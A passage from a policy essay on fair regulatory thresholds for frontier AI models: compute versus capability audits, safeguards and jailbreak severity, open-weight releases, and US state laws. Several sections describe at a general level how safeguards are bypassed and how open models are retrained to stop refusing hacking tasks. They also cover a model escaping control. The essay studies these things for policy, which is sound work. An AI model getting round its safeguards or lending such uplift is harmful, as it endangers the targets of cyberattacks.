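| Any one of three | 27% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| At least two of three | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% | 0.2% | 40% |

Requiring a model to reach the cut-off on two of the three tests reduces every kind of error compared with using a single test. The reduction would be smaller if the tests shared a weakness, such as the same poor harness. Requiring all three is also easy to exploit, because a developer can avoid regulation by lowering its model's score on only one.

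This reasoning applies only to tests of the same ability. If the tests cover hacking, biological weapons and automated research, a rule that requires two high scores would exempt a model that is extremely dangerous in only one area. The regulator should therefore cover any model that crosses the threshold for at least one harm, but use several tests to decide whether it has crossed each threshold.

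### An audit for any threshold rule

Anyone with a list of models and their abilities can check how well a rule treats comparable models alike:

1. Choose a measure of the relevant ability, and fix the margins for "comparable" and "clearly dissimilar" before looking at the results.
2. List the models and every possible pair. With *n* models there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs.
3. Count the comparable pairs that the rule separates.
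4. Count the dissimilar pairs that it puts on the same side.
5. Count the dissimilar pairs that it separates the wrong way round, so that the weaker model has the heavier duties.
6. Mark missing data, and give the lowest and highest counts that the gaps allow.

The wrong-way count is easy to forget, but without it a rule that restricted only weak models would look excellent, because it would separate every weak model from every strong one.

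Twelve models from 2025 and 2026 can serve as an example. Their scores come from Epoch AI's general index as of 1 September 2026, and their compute estimates come from its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models. A general index suits an audit of the EU's rule, but an audit of a rule on hacking could use Epoch AI's cyber index.

Here, models are comparable if their scores are less than 3 points apart and clearly dissimilar if the gap is at least 10 points. Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 3 points is about a 1.5-fold difference in the length of task a model can complete, and 10 points is a fourfold difference.

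The audit compares the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds with an ability threshold of 148, which many models score close to. "Over" means above the threshold.

| Model | Release | Index score (90% interval) | Training compute in FLOP (Epoch AI's confidence) | 10^25 | 10^26 | Ability 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | 3.8 × 10^26 (likely) | Over | Over | Under |
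| Grok 3 | Apr 2025 | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) | 3.5 × 10^26 (likely) | Over | Over | Under |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 3.5 × 10^24 (confident) | Under | Under | Under |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | 3.3 × 10^25 (likely) | Over | Under | Under |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 146.5 (144.8–147.7) | 4.2 × 10^24 (likely) | Under | Under | Under |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | Over | Over | Under |
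| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) | 5.8 × 10^24 (likely) | Under | Under | Over |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | 9.7 × 10^24 (likely) | Under | Under | Over |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Over | Under | Over |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | **Missing** | ? | ? | Over |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | **Missing** | ? | ? | Over |
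| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | **Missing** | ? | ? | Over |

The nine models with compute estimates form 36 pairs, of which 13 are comparable and 6 are clearly dissimilar. All twelve models form 66 pairs, of which 15 are comparable and 31 are clearly dissimilar. The results below include another ability line, at 155.

| Line | Models | Comparable pairs separated | Dissimilar pairs on the same side | Dissimilar pairs the wrong way round |
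|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Nine | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Nine | 6 of 13 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Ability 148 | Nine | 4 of 13 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Ability 155 | Nine | 0 of 13 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | All twelve | 8 to 10 of 15 | 13 to 16 of 31 | 3 to 17 of 31 |
| 10^26 FLOP | All twelve | 6 to 8 of 15 | 10 to 17 of 31 | 5 to 14 of 31 |
| Ability 148 | All twelve | 4 of 15 | 7 of 31 | 0 of 31 |
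| Ability 155 | All twelve | 0 of 15 | 6 of 31 | 0 of 31 |

Both compute lines do badly. The 10^25 line separates more than half of the comparable pairs among the nine models. The 10^26 line separates slightly fewer, but it gets none of the six clearly dissimilar pairs right. It covers GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which scores 12 points higher. Grok 4, from the American developer xAI, had the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list. It used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, yet their scores are less than half a point apart.

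Changing the margin barely affects the ranking. If models up to five points apart count as comparable, the nine models form 17 comparable pairs. The 10^25 line separates 10 of these pairs, the 10^26 line separates 8, and the ability line at 148 separates 6.

The margin matters more for the models in the June dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are 1.4 points apart, so they are comparable in general ability. GPT-5.5 is 3.8 points behind Fable 5, so they are comparable with a five-point margin but not a three-point one.

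### How far to trust the audit

The audit is biased in favor of the ability lines because it uses the same index to draw them and to decide which models are comparable. An ability line can therefore never regulate the weaker model in a pair and exempt the stronger one, as measured by that index. A regulator should draw the line with one set of tests and audit it with another.

The result also depends on which models are included. The line at 155 separates no comparable pairs only because none of the twelve models scores between 150 and 158. On Epoch AI's full September list, eleven models are within one point of 155, six below it and five above, so the line would separate at least 30 comparable pairs. A real audit has to include every model on the market, because otherwise its author can make almost any rule look good by leaving out comparable models that the rule separates.

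An index score can also change while the model stays the same, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive. Between the May and September tables, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark fell from above 155 to below it, while GPT-5.2 Pro rose above it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's earlier comparison of American and Chinese models, almost two points less than in September. A regulator that used such an index should keep one version for a fixed period and have models near the cut-off retested. With a cut-off of 148, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need retesting because their intervals include 148.

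However, overlapping intervals are a poor way to decide whether two models are comparable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each interval describes a model's position relative to two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a new statistical method introduced in November 2026 allows direct comparisons between models. The method produces thousands of plausible sets of scores. An auditor could call two models comparable only if their scores are less than three points apart in, say, 90% of the sets.

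Compute estimates are even less reliable. In a 2025 survey of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25, about a sixth of its later estimate, which is above the 10^26 line. With the older estimate, the 10^26 line would still separate six comparable pairs among the nine models, but it would put four dissimilar pairs on the same side instead of one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below the 10^25 line, well within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts. The 2025 survey also found 22 models that were probably below 10^25, though Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule out that they were above it.

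The missing compute estimates are the most serious gap, because they concern the three most capable models in the example. The May table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it predates Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The three models marked as missing are probably all above 10^25 FLOP, but it is much less clear whether they are above 10^26, so the number of wrong-way pairs under the 10^26 line could range from 5 to 14.

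Auditors should leave missing compute figures marked as missing until developers supply them, rather than estimate them from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated compute this way for some models in 2025, and when it checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would also make the audit circular. It assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute, so a compute threshold would appear to treat comparable models alike even if it didn't.

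## Counting safeguards and the form of release

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack, but most users only get the model with its safeguards on. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to compare models without safeguards or to compare what a determined user can get from each model as released. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical without safeguards, but a determined user may be able to get much more from one than from the other when both are used as released.

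### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Because the two share one underlying model, a test of the bare model would give them the same score, apart from random variation. The regulator would have to restrict both or neither, and the June directive did restrict both. This approach is simple and accounts for the risk of theft, since a thief who copies a model's parameters gets its abilities without the classifiers. But it gives developers no reason to build good safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, and under a bare-model rule their work would not have affected whether the model was restricted.

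The regulator could instead look at what an ordinary user gets. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. On this test, Fable 5 would look about as capable as Opus 4.8 for dangerous hacking requests, and Mythos 5 would look much more dangerous. However, the rule isn't meant to stop ordinary users.

A better test gives skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and money to get past the safeguards, then measures what they can get the model to do. The result for Fable 5 depends on what the bypass that Amazon found let users do. Anthropic says it gave them only routine abilities that GPT-5.5 also offered, while US officials say it gave them the full abilities of Mythos 5. For Mythos 5 itself, the main question is whether a criminal could get access, perhaps by deceiving Anthropic or stealing a partner's login.

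The regulator needs to measure what a model can do without safeguards to decide how well the developer must protect it from theft and from misuse by staff. It also needs to measure what a determined user can get from the model with safeguards in place to decide who may use it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then be subject to the same security requirements but different conditions of release.

### Four standards for safeguards

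The strictest standard requires safeguards that nobody can bypass. Anthropic argued in June that no developer could meet it, because every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow bypasses and someone will probably find broad ones eventually. The company said that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

Skilled attackers often get past safeguards within a few attempts, so the factual part of this argument is strong. But that doesn't mean a regulator must accept imperfect safeguards. If an ability is dangerous enough and no safeguard can contain it, the regulator could reasonably keep the model from the public. Officials feared something like this in June, when they believed the public could reach Mythos 5's full abilities and wanted time to strengthen the government's own defences. The two sides mainly disagreed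 about how much the bypass unlocked.

A second standard allows narrow bypasses but not universal ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor bypass gets a user only into this margin. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Fable 5 met this standard at launch, as far as anyone knew, but failure to find a universal bypass is weak evidence unless testers have searched hard. A rival whose testers had spent 50 hours searching could make the same claim as Anthropic, whose testers had spent thousands. A single narrow bypass may also be enough for an attacker who needs only one ability.

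The regulator could also set a minimum amount of money or hours of expert work that breaking the safeguards must require. This would allow different models to be compared on a common scale. Its weakness is that once one person breaks a model's safeguards and publishes the method, everyone else can use it without spending that money or time.

The last standard is fast detection and repair. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study bypasses, and it had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the June directive. Monitoring also makes repeated attempts harder. Suppose each attempt at a bypass has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. (These figures are invented.) The chance of success before the account closes is:

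**0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%**

The attacker would need about six accounts on average. That is a real obstacle if the company checks identities, but a minor one if anyone can open an account in a minute. Without monitoring, one account would eventually be enough.

A workable rule would combine these standards. It would require that the same expert team spend the same number of hours attacking each model without finding a broad bypass, and that the developer repair serious bypasses by a deadline. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The design is sound, but Anthropic was testing its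 own product against a competitor's. A regulator would need a neutral team and some attacks that neither developer had prepared for.

### A proposed scale of severity

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a bypass on four questions:

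- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The total gives a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If a bypass adds nothing beyond existing tools, reviewers stop at the first question and rate the bypass 0.

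The June bypass would probably rate 0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit, but it would score highly on at least the first two questions if the officials are right. The scale would have made the dispute easier to settle, because a neutral laboratory with Amazon's report could have tested which side was right.

The first question compares a bypass with the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The bypass would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. This comparison makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a bypass. As a rule for restricting models, it has the same problem as any moving baseline, since each powerful new open-weight model would make bypasses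 of closed models look less serious.

The scale also can't rate a model that has no safeguards, because there is nothing to bypass. If a regulator counted severe bypasses, an unprotected model would have none and would look safe. The scale is therefore useful for deciding how quickly a developer must act, but not for comparing the danger of two models.

### Why open-weight models are different

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use it. Researchers have retrained well-behaved open models to stop refusing dangerous tasks with little effort, according to Newsroom America's report on GLM-5.3 (2026). A determined user can therefore get nearly all of the capability the model would have without safeguards.

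Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company also said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. But users who run the model on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring. The delay may have been more useful, because it gave defenders some time to prepare.

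In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with closed models whose safeguards were off. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was much weaker. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

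The gap soon narrowed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### The exemption from the US review

The US review framework of August 2026 exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) names the chipmaker Nvidia among the developers that benefit. Officials could still review open-weight models later if their abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

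The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so its reasons for exempting open-weight models are unclear. One likely reason is that open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones in August. This is a weak reason for an exemption because a capability threshold already leaves out less capable models. The exemption affects only open-weight models above the threshold.

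There are better arguments for treating open models leniently. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that open models help prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Users can also run them privately, adapt them to particular jobs and study their safety. Because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a voluntary American review would mostly burden American developers while leaving the Chinese models unreviewed.

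The researcher Nathan Lambert points out that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly linked attack is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators may struggle to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

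These arguments are good against a ban but much weaker against a short, voluntary test. A developer can repair a closed model after release, but the period before publication is the last chance to deal with a problem in an open one. The exemption therefore removes the review where a mistake would be hardest to correct. A better policy would be to test open-weight models above the first filter before publication, with the government paying for smaller developers, and to decide separately whether any result should prevent publication.

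### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model made by training Kimi K3 further. Moonshot tried to make it less useful for hacking by changing what it learned. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose with further training and traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

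Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for two other open-weight models.

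| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. More attempts would probably narrow the difference. If attempts were independent, six would raise the scores to about 96% and 99%, although real gains would be smaller because some tasks are much harder than others. Someone with suitable data could also train the missing skills back in.

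Moonshot wanted to avoid making open-weight models the most capable hacking tools available. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help defenders, such as teams checking old software. But closed models on public sale have their safeguards on, so their users haven't had three months with the models' full hacking ability, whereas anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets nearly everything it can do.

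Britain's AI Security Institute tested the resulting model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, although neither model completed the hardest (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Moonshot had published the weights in early November, five months after the US government restricted Mythos 5. Removing training data is worth doing, but in this case it did not stop the model from reaching a level of ability that the US government had recently treated as too dangerous to export.

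### The export rule of January 2025

An earlier American rule regulated closed models partly by comparing them with open ones. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which was mostly about AI chips but also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not control published weights, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, shortly before companies had to comply with most of it.

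The second exemption rested on the view that there is little point in stopping a foreign buyer from obtaining one model's weights if the buyer can download a better model. Judging a closed model against a published one in this way is sounder than Moonshot's comparison, which judges an open model against a closed one with safeguards, because a published model makes its full ability available to everyone and safeguards make only part of a closed model's ability available.

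The exemption also had weaknesses. One company anywhere in the world could loosen the controls on every closed model by publishing the weights of a stronger one. If "powerful" meant general ability, an open-weight model that was poor at hacking could exempt a closed model that was much better at it. A regulator that revived the exemption would need to compare models on the ability it wanted to control.

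### A comparison rule for each form of access

The regulator can set one limit on how much dangerous capability unapproved people may get from a model, and test each form of access differently to see whether the model stays within that limit.

| Form of access | What to compare | Other conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | The bare model's ability, with other models offered to vetted users | Equally strict vetting and protection against theft | Mythos 5 |
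| Public, through the company's service | What the same expert team can get from each model in a fixed number of hours | Monitoring, and a deadline for repairing serious bypasses | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
| Open weights | The bare model's ability, after testers try to restore any skills the developer removed | Testing before publication | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Under this rule, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would be comparable if experts could get similar hacking abilities from both, even if Fable 5's underlying model were much stronger. Kimi K3.1 Pro would face the same limit as Fable 5, but safeguards that its users can remove would not count.

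Developers of open-weight models will object, correctly, that their models face heavier restrictions than closed models with the same capability before safeguards. This could strengthen the largest companies, which can afford elaborate safeguards. The difference is still justified for severe dangers, because an open model gives the public more of that capability. It would not be justified for ordinary risks, or if the regulator credited closed models for safeguards it had never tested.

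Crediting safeguards can also reward developers for blocking too much. A model that refused every question about computers would easily pass the bypass test but be useless to defenders. Anthropic widened Fable 5's safety margin knowing this would block more harmless requests. The regulator should therefore measure how often each model refuses legitimate work and publish that rate with the bypass test result.

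A new bypass could also change a public model's status overnight, as happened with Fable 5. A repair period would prevent most sudden withdrawals, but the regulator would need the power to suspend access immediately if attackers were already using a severe bypass. The length of the repair period should depend on the severity of the bypass, and the same periods should apply to every developer.

The hardest objection to the rule is that no national regulator can enforce it against open-weight models published abroad. Once such a model is available, the regulator should consider relaxing the restriction for every comparable closed model, but only for the ability the open model has shown in tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the cyber ranges could be a reason to reconsider limits on hacking at the level of Mythos 5, but they have no bearing on limits on help with biological weapons.

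## Thresholds based on developer size, number of users and structural risk

Two models can have the same test scores even though one developer has a few thousand customers and the other serves hundreds of millions of people and supplies hospitals and banks. California, New York and Illinois impose heavier duties on larger developers, and a California bill of December 2026 would do so based on research spending. Size can justify some unequal duties, but it is a poor way to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities.

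### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

All three states use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A large frontier developer has trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under common control.

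California passed its law, SB 53, first, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53's approach as "very light-touch". New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer consider the similarities between the two laws more important than the differences. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares all three laws and supports starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

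The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition.

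The table draws on the statutes, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the final law may differ in detail. The Illinois dates also appear in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

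| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Duties of every frontier developer | A short public report on each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections | The same, without the whistleblower protections | The same as California |
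| Extra duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report regularly on risks from internal use | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Registration by large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
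| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
| Highest civil penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

New York's legislature also originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

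Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but the civil penalties in the table apply only to large ones. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so it may matter less than the bad publicity.

According to KPMG (2026), New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, while the other two states do not. If a university and a company trained equally capable models, only the company would have duties in New York. That is reasonable while the university keeps its model in the laboratory, but much less reasonable if it publishes the weights.

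New York's amendments of March 2026 removed a RAISE Act provision that dealt directly with comparable models, according to Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The provision covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the two had similar capabilities and the smaller one cost more than $5 million in computing. But the original Act applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would therefore have been exempt even before the amendments.

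### Developers' own thresholds in the state laws

Each of the three states requires large developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but none sets the thresholds itself. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

A developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one has promised an outside test for any model that passes a certain score and the other only an internal review. If neither model gets an outside test, only the first company can be fined. New York requires more detail than California, and Illinois will have auditors check that companies keep their promises, but neither requirement makes companies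 promise the same things.

The definition of catastrophic risk does more for equal treatment. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. For information, this sets a baseline without AI, so developers can't use one careless release to excuse all the later ones.

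### The case for regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that frontier AI rules should apply to the large companies doing the most advanced work, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They argued that a law that regulates one model at a time can miss risks that come from the company as a whole, such as weak security or careless use of a model before its release, and has to be updated for every new way of building models.

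Company size is also easy to establish. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and to favour ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Revenue does well on all three criteria. Testing a model's hacking ability requires a finished model and a skilled team, so it does badly on at least two.

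Cost is another argument for exempting small companies. Suppose a framework, regular reports and an audit cost $5 million a year. That would be 1% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, but 50% for one with $10 million.

However, revenue is a weak guide to what a company can build. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product has no revenue. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would count as large because the chain's sales are included. The states also use the previous year's figure, so a developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Research spending would identify the laboratory without a product, but it is harder to verify because companies can disagree about what counts as research.

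### Small developers with dangerous models

The main objection to regulating by developer size is that a small company can build or copy a dangerous model. California's legislature accepted this when it passed SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

For example, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly match GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, but neither was trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model in any of the three states, whatever its developer's revenue.

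Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that AB 1, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place independent evaluators inside frontier companies. Both models would still fall below the new threshold, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

A developer's size matters least for harms that need only one copy of a model. Suppose ten companies have models that are equally good at designing a biological weapon. Nine are large and have excellent safeguards, while the tenth is small, is exempt from the rules and has no safeguards. A terrorist will use the tenth company's model, so the other nine companies' safeguards will achieve very little.

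Regulating large developers can still provide early warning. New abilities have mostly appeared first at companies that spend heavily, and open-weight models have recently followed about six months later. A government that learns of a dangerous ability from a large developer has those months to prepare, but it needs a different rule for the smaller developers that develop it later.

The heavier state duties apply only if the company is large and its model is above the compute threshold. This exempts large companies that train only small models, but also a small company with a very dangerous model. As more models pass 10^26 operations, revenue will increasingly determine who has the heavier duties. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list the choice of companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California carries out its law.

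### California's SB 27

According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026), State Senator Josh Becker and California Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill is meant to slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it is aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories.

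Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain the details. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. A "very large frontier developer" is a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay. From April 2027, such a company would face two limits:

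- **A cap on research computing.** The company could use only a certain percentage of its computing for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A waiting period.** For some time after the last change to a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the company could sell, test or further train the model, or use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research.

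The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing for safety work.

Research spending is a sensible measure for this purpose. A company can speed up AI research far more if it can run a million copies of a model than if it can run a hundred, even though every copy would get the same score on a test. A waiting period that applies only to large developers can therefore make sense, although customers could use the same model for the same work immediately.

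The $1 billion threshold still creates a sharp boundary. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two developers each have computing worth $2 billion a year, and the cap is 40%. Last year one spent $1.1 billion on frontier research and the other spent $900 million. The first may now use at most $800 million of computing for research. The second has no cap until its spending passes $1 billion, so for a time the company that spent less may be able to do more research.

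If the first developer also pays its researchers $150 million, its total falls to $950 million and it drops out of the category. It could then expand its research until the cap applied again. A lower threshold for leaving than for entering would prevent much of this.

Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about ways around the 10^25 threshold. A company could do its research with smaller models, which may soon be better than the older large ones that have completed the waiting period. It might also escape the cap if its spending on research with larger models stayed below $1 billion. Start-ups could use the newest models without a waiting period, and their discoveries might reach the large developers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

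They also find the bill's measure of computing unfair. It counts operations but lets each developer choose how to count them, so a company with many kinds of chips has more ways to make its research share look small. Two companies doing the same amount of research could report different percentages. Independent checks of these figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

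### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which many people, companies or governments act. The two usual categories of AI risk, misuse (someone uses a system to do harm) and accidents (a system does something nobody intended), concentrate on the last step before the harm.

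One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it much easier to find another country's hidden missiles, that country may fear losing them in a surprise attack and become more willing to fire first. This raises the danger of war even though the AI works perfectly and nobody has misused it.

A test of one model can't detect this kind of risk, because the risk depends on what surrounds the model. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and any model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one hospital a day loses its system, whether they all use the same model or different ones.

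If all 100 hospitals use the same model, there is a 1% chance that every one of them will lose its system on the same day. If they are divided equally among ten models that fail independently, the chance that at least half will lose their systems together is:

**P(at least 5 of 10 models fail) ≈ 252 × 0.01^5 ≈ 1 in 40 million**

A tester would find the same failure rate for every model in both cases. The difference comes from how many hospitals share a model, which no test of the model could measure.

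The three state laws largely leave structural risk out because they define catastrophic risk by a single incident. A gradual loss of skills in hospitals, or a race that leads every developer to test less, would not count. Many of these harms may be easier to control in the industries that use AI. For example, a hospital regulator is more likely than an AI company to know which wards would have to close during an outage. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in those industries is as important as managing frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone.

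### What a regulator could measure

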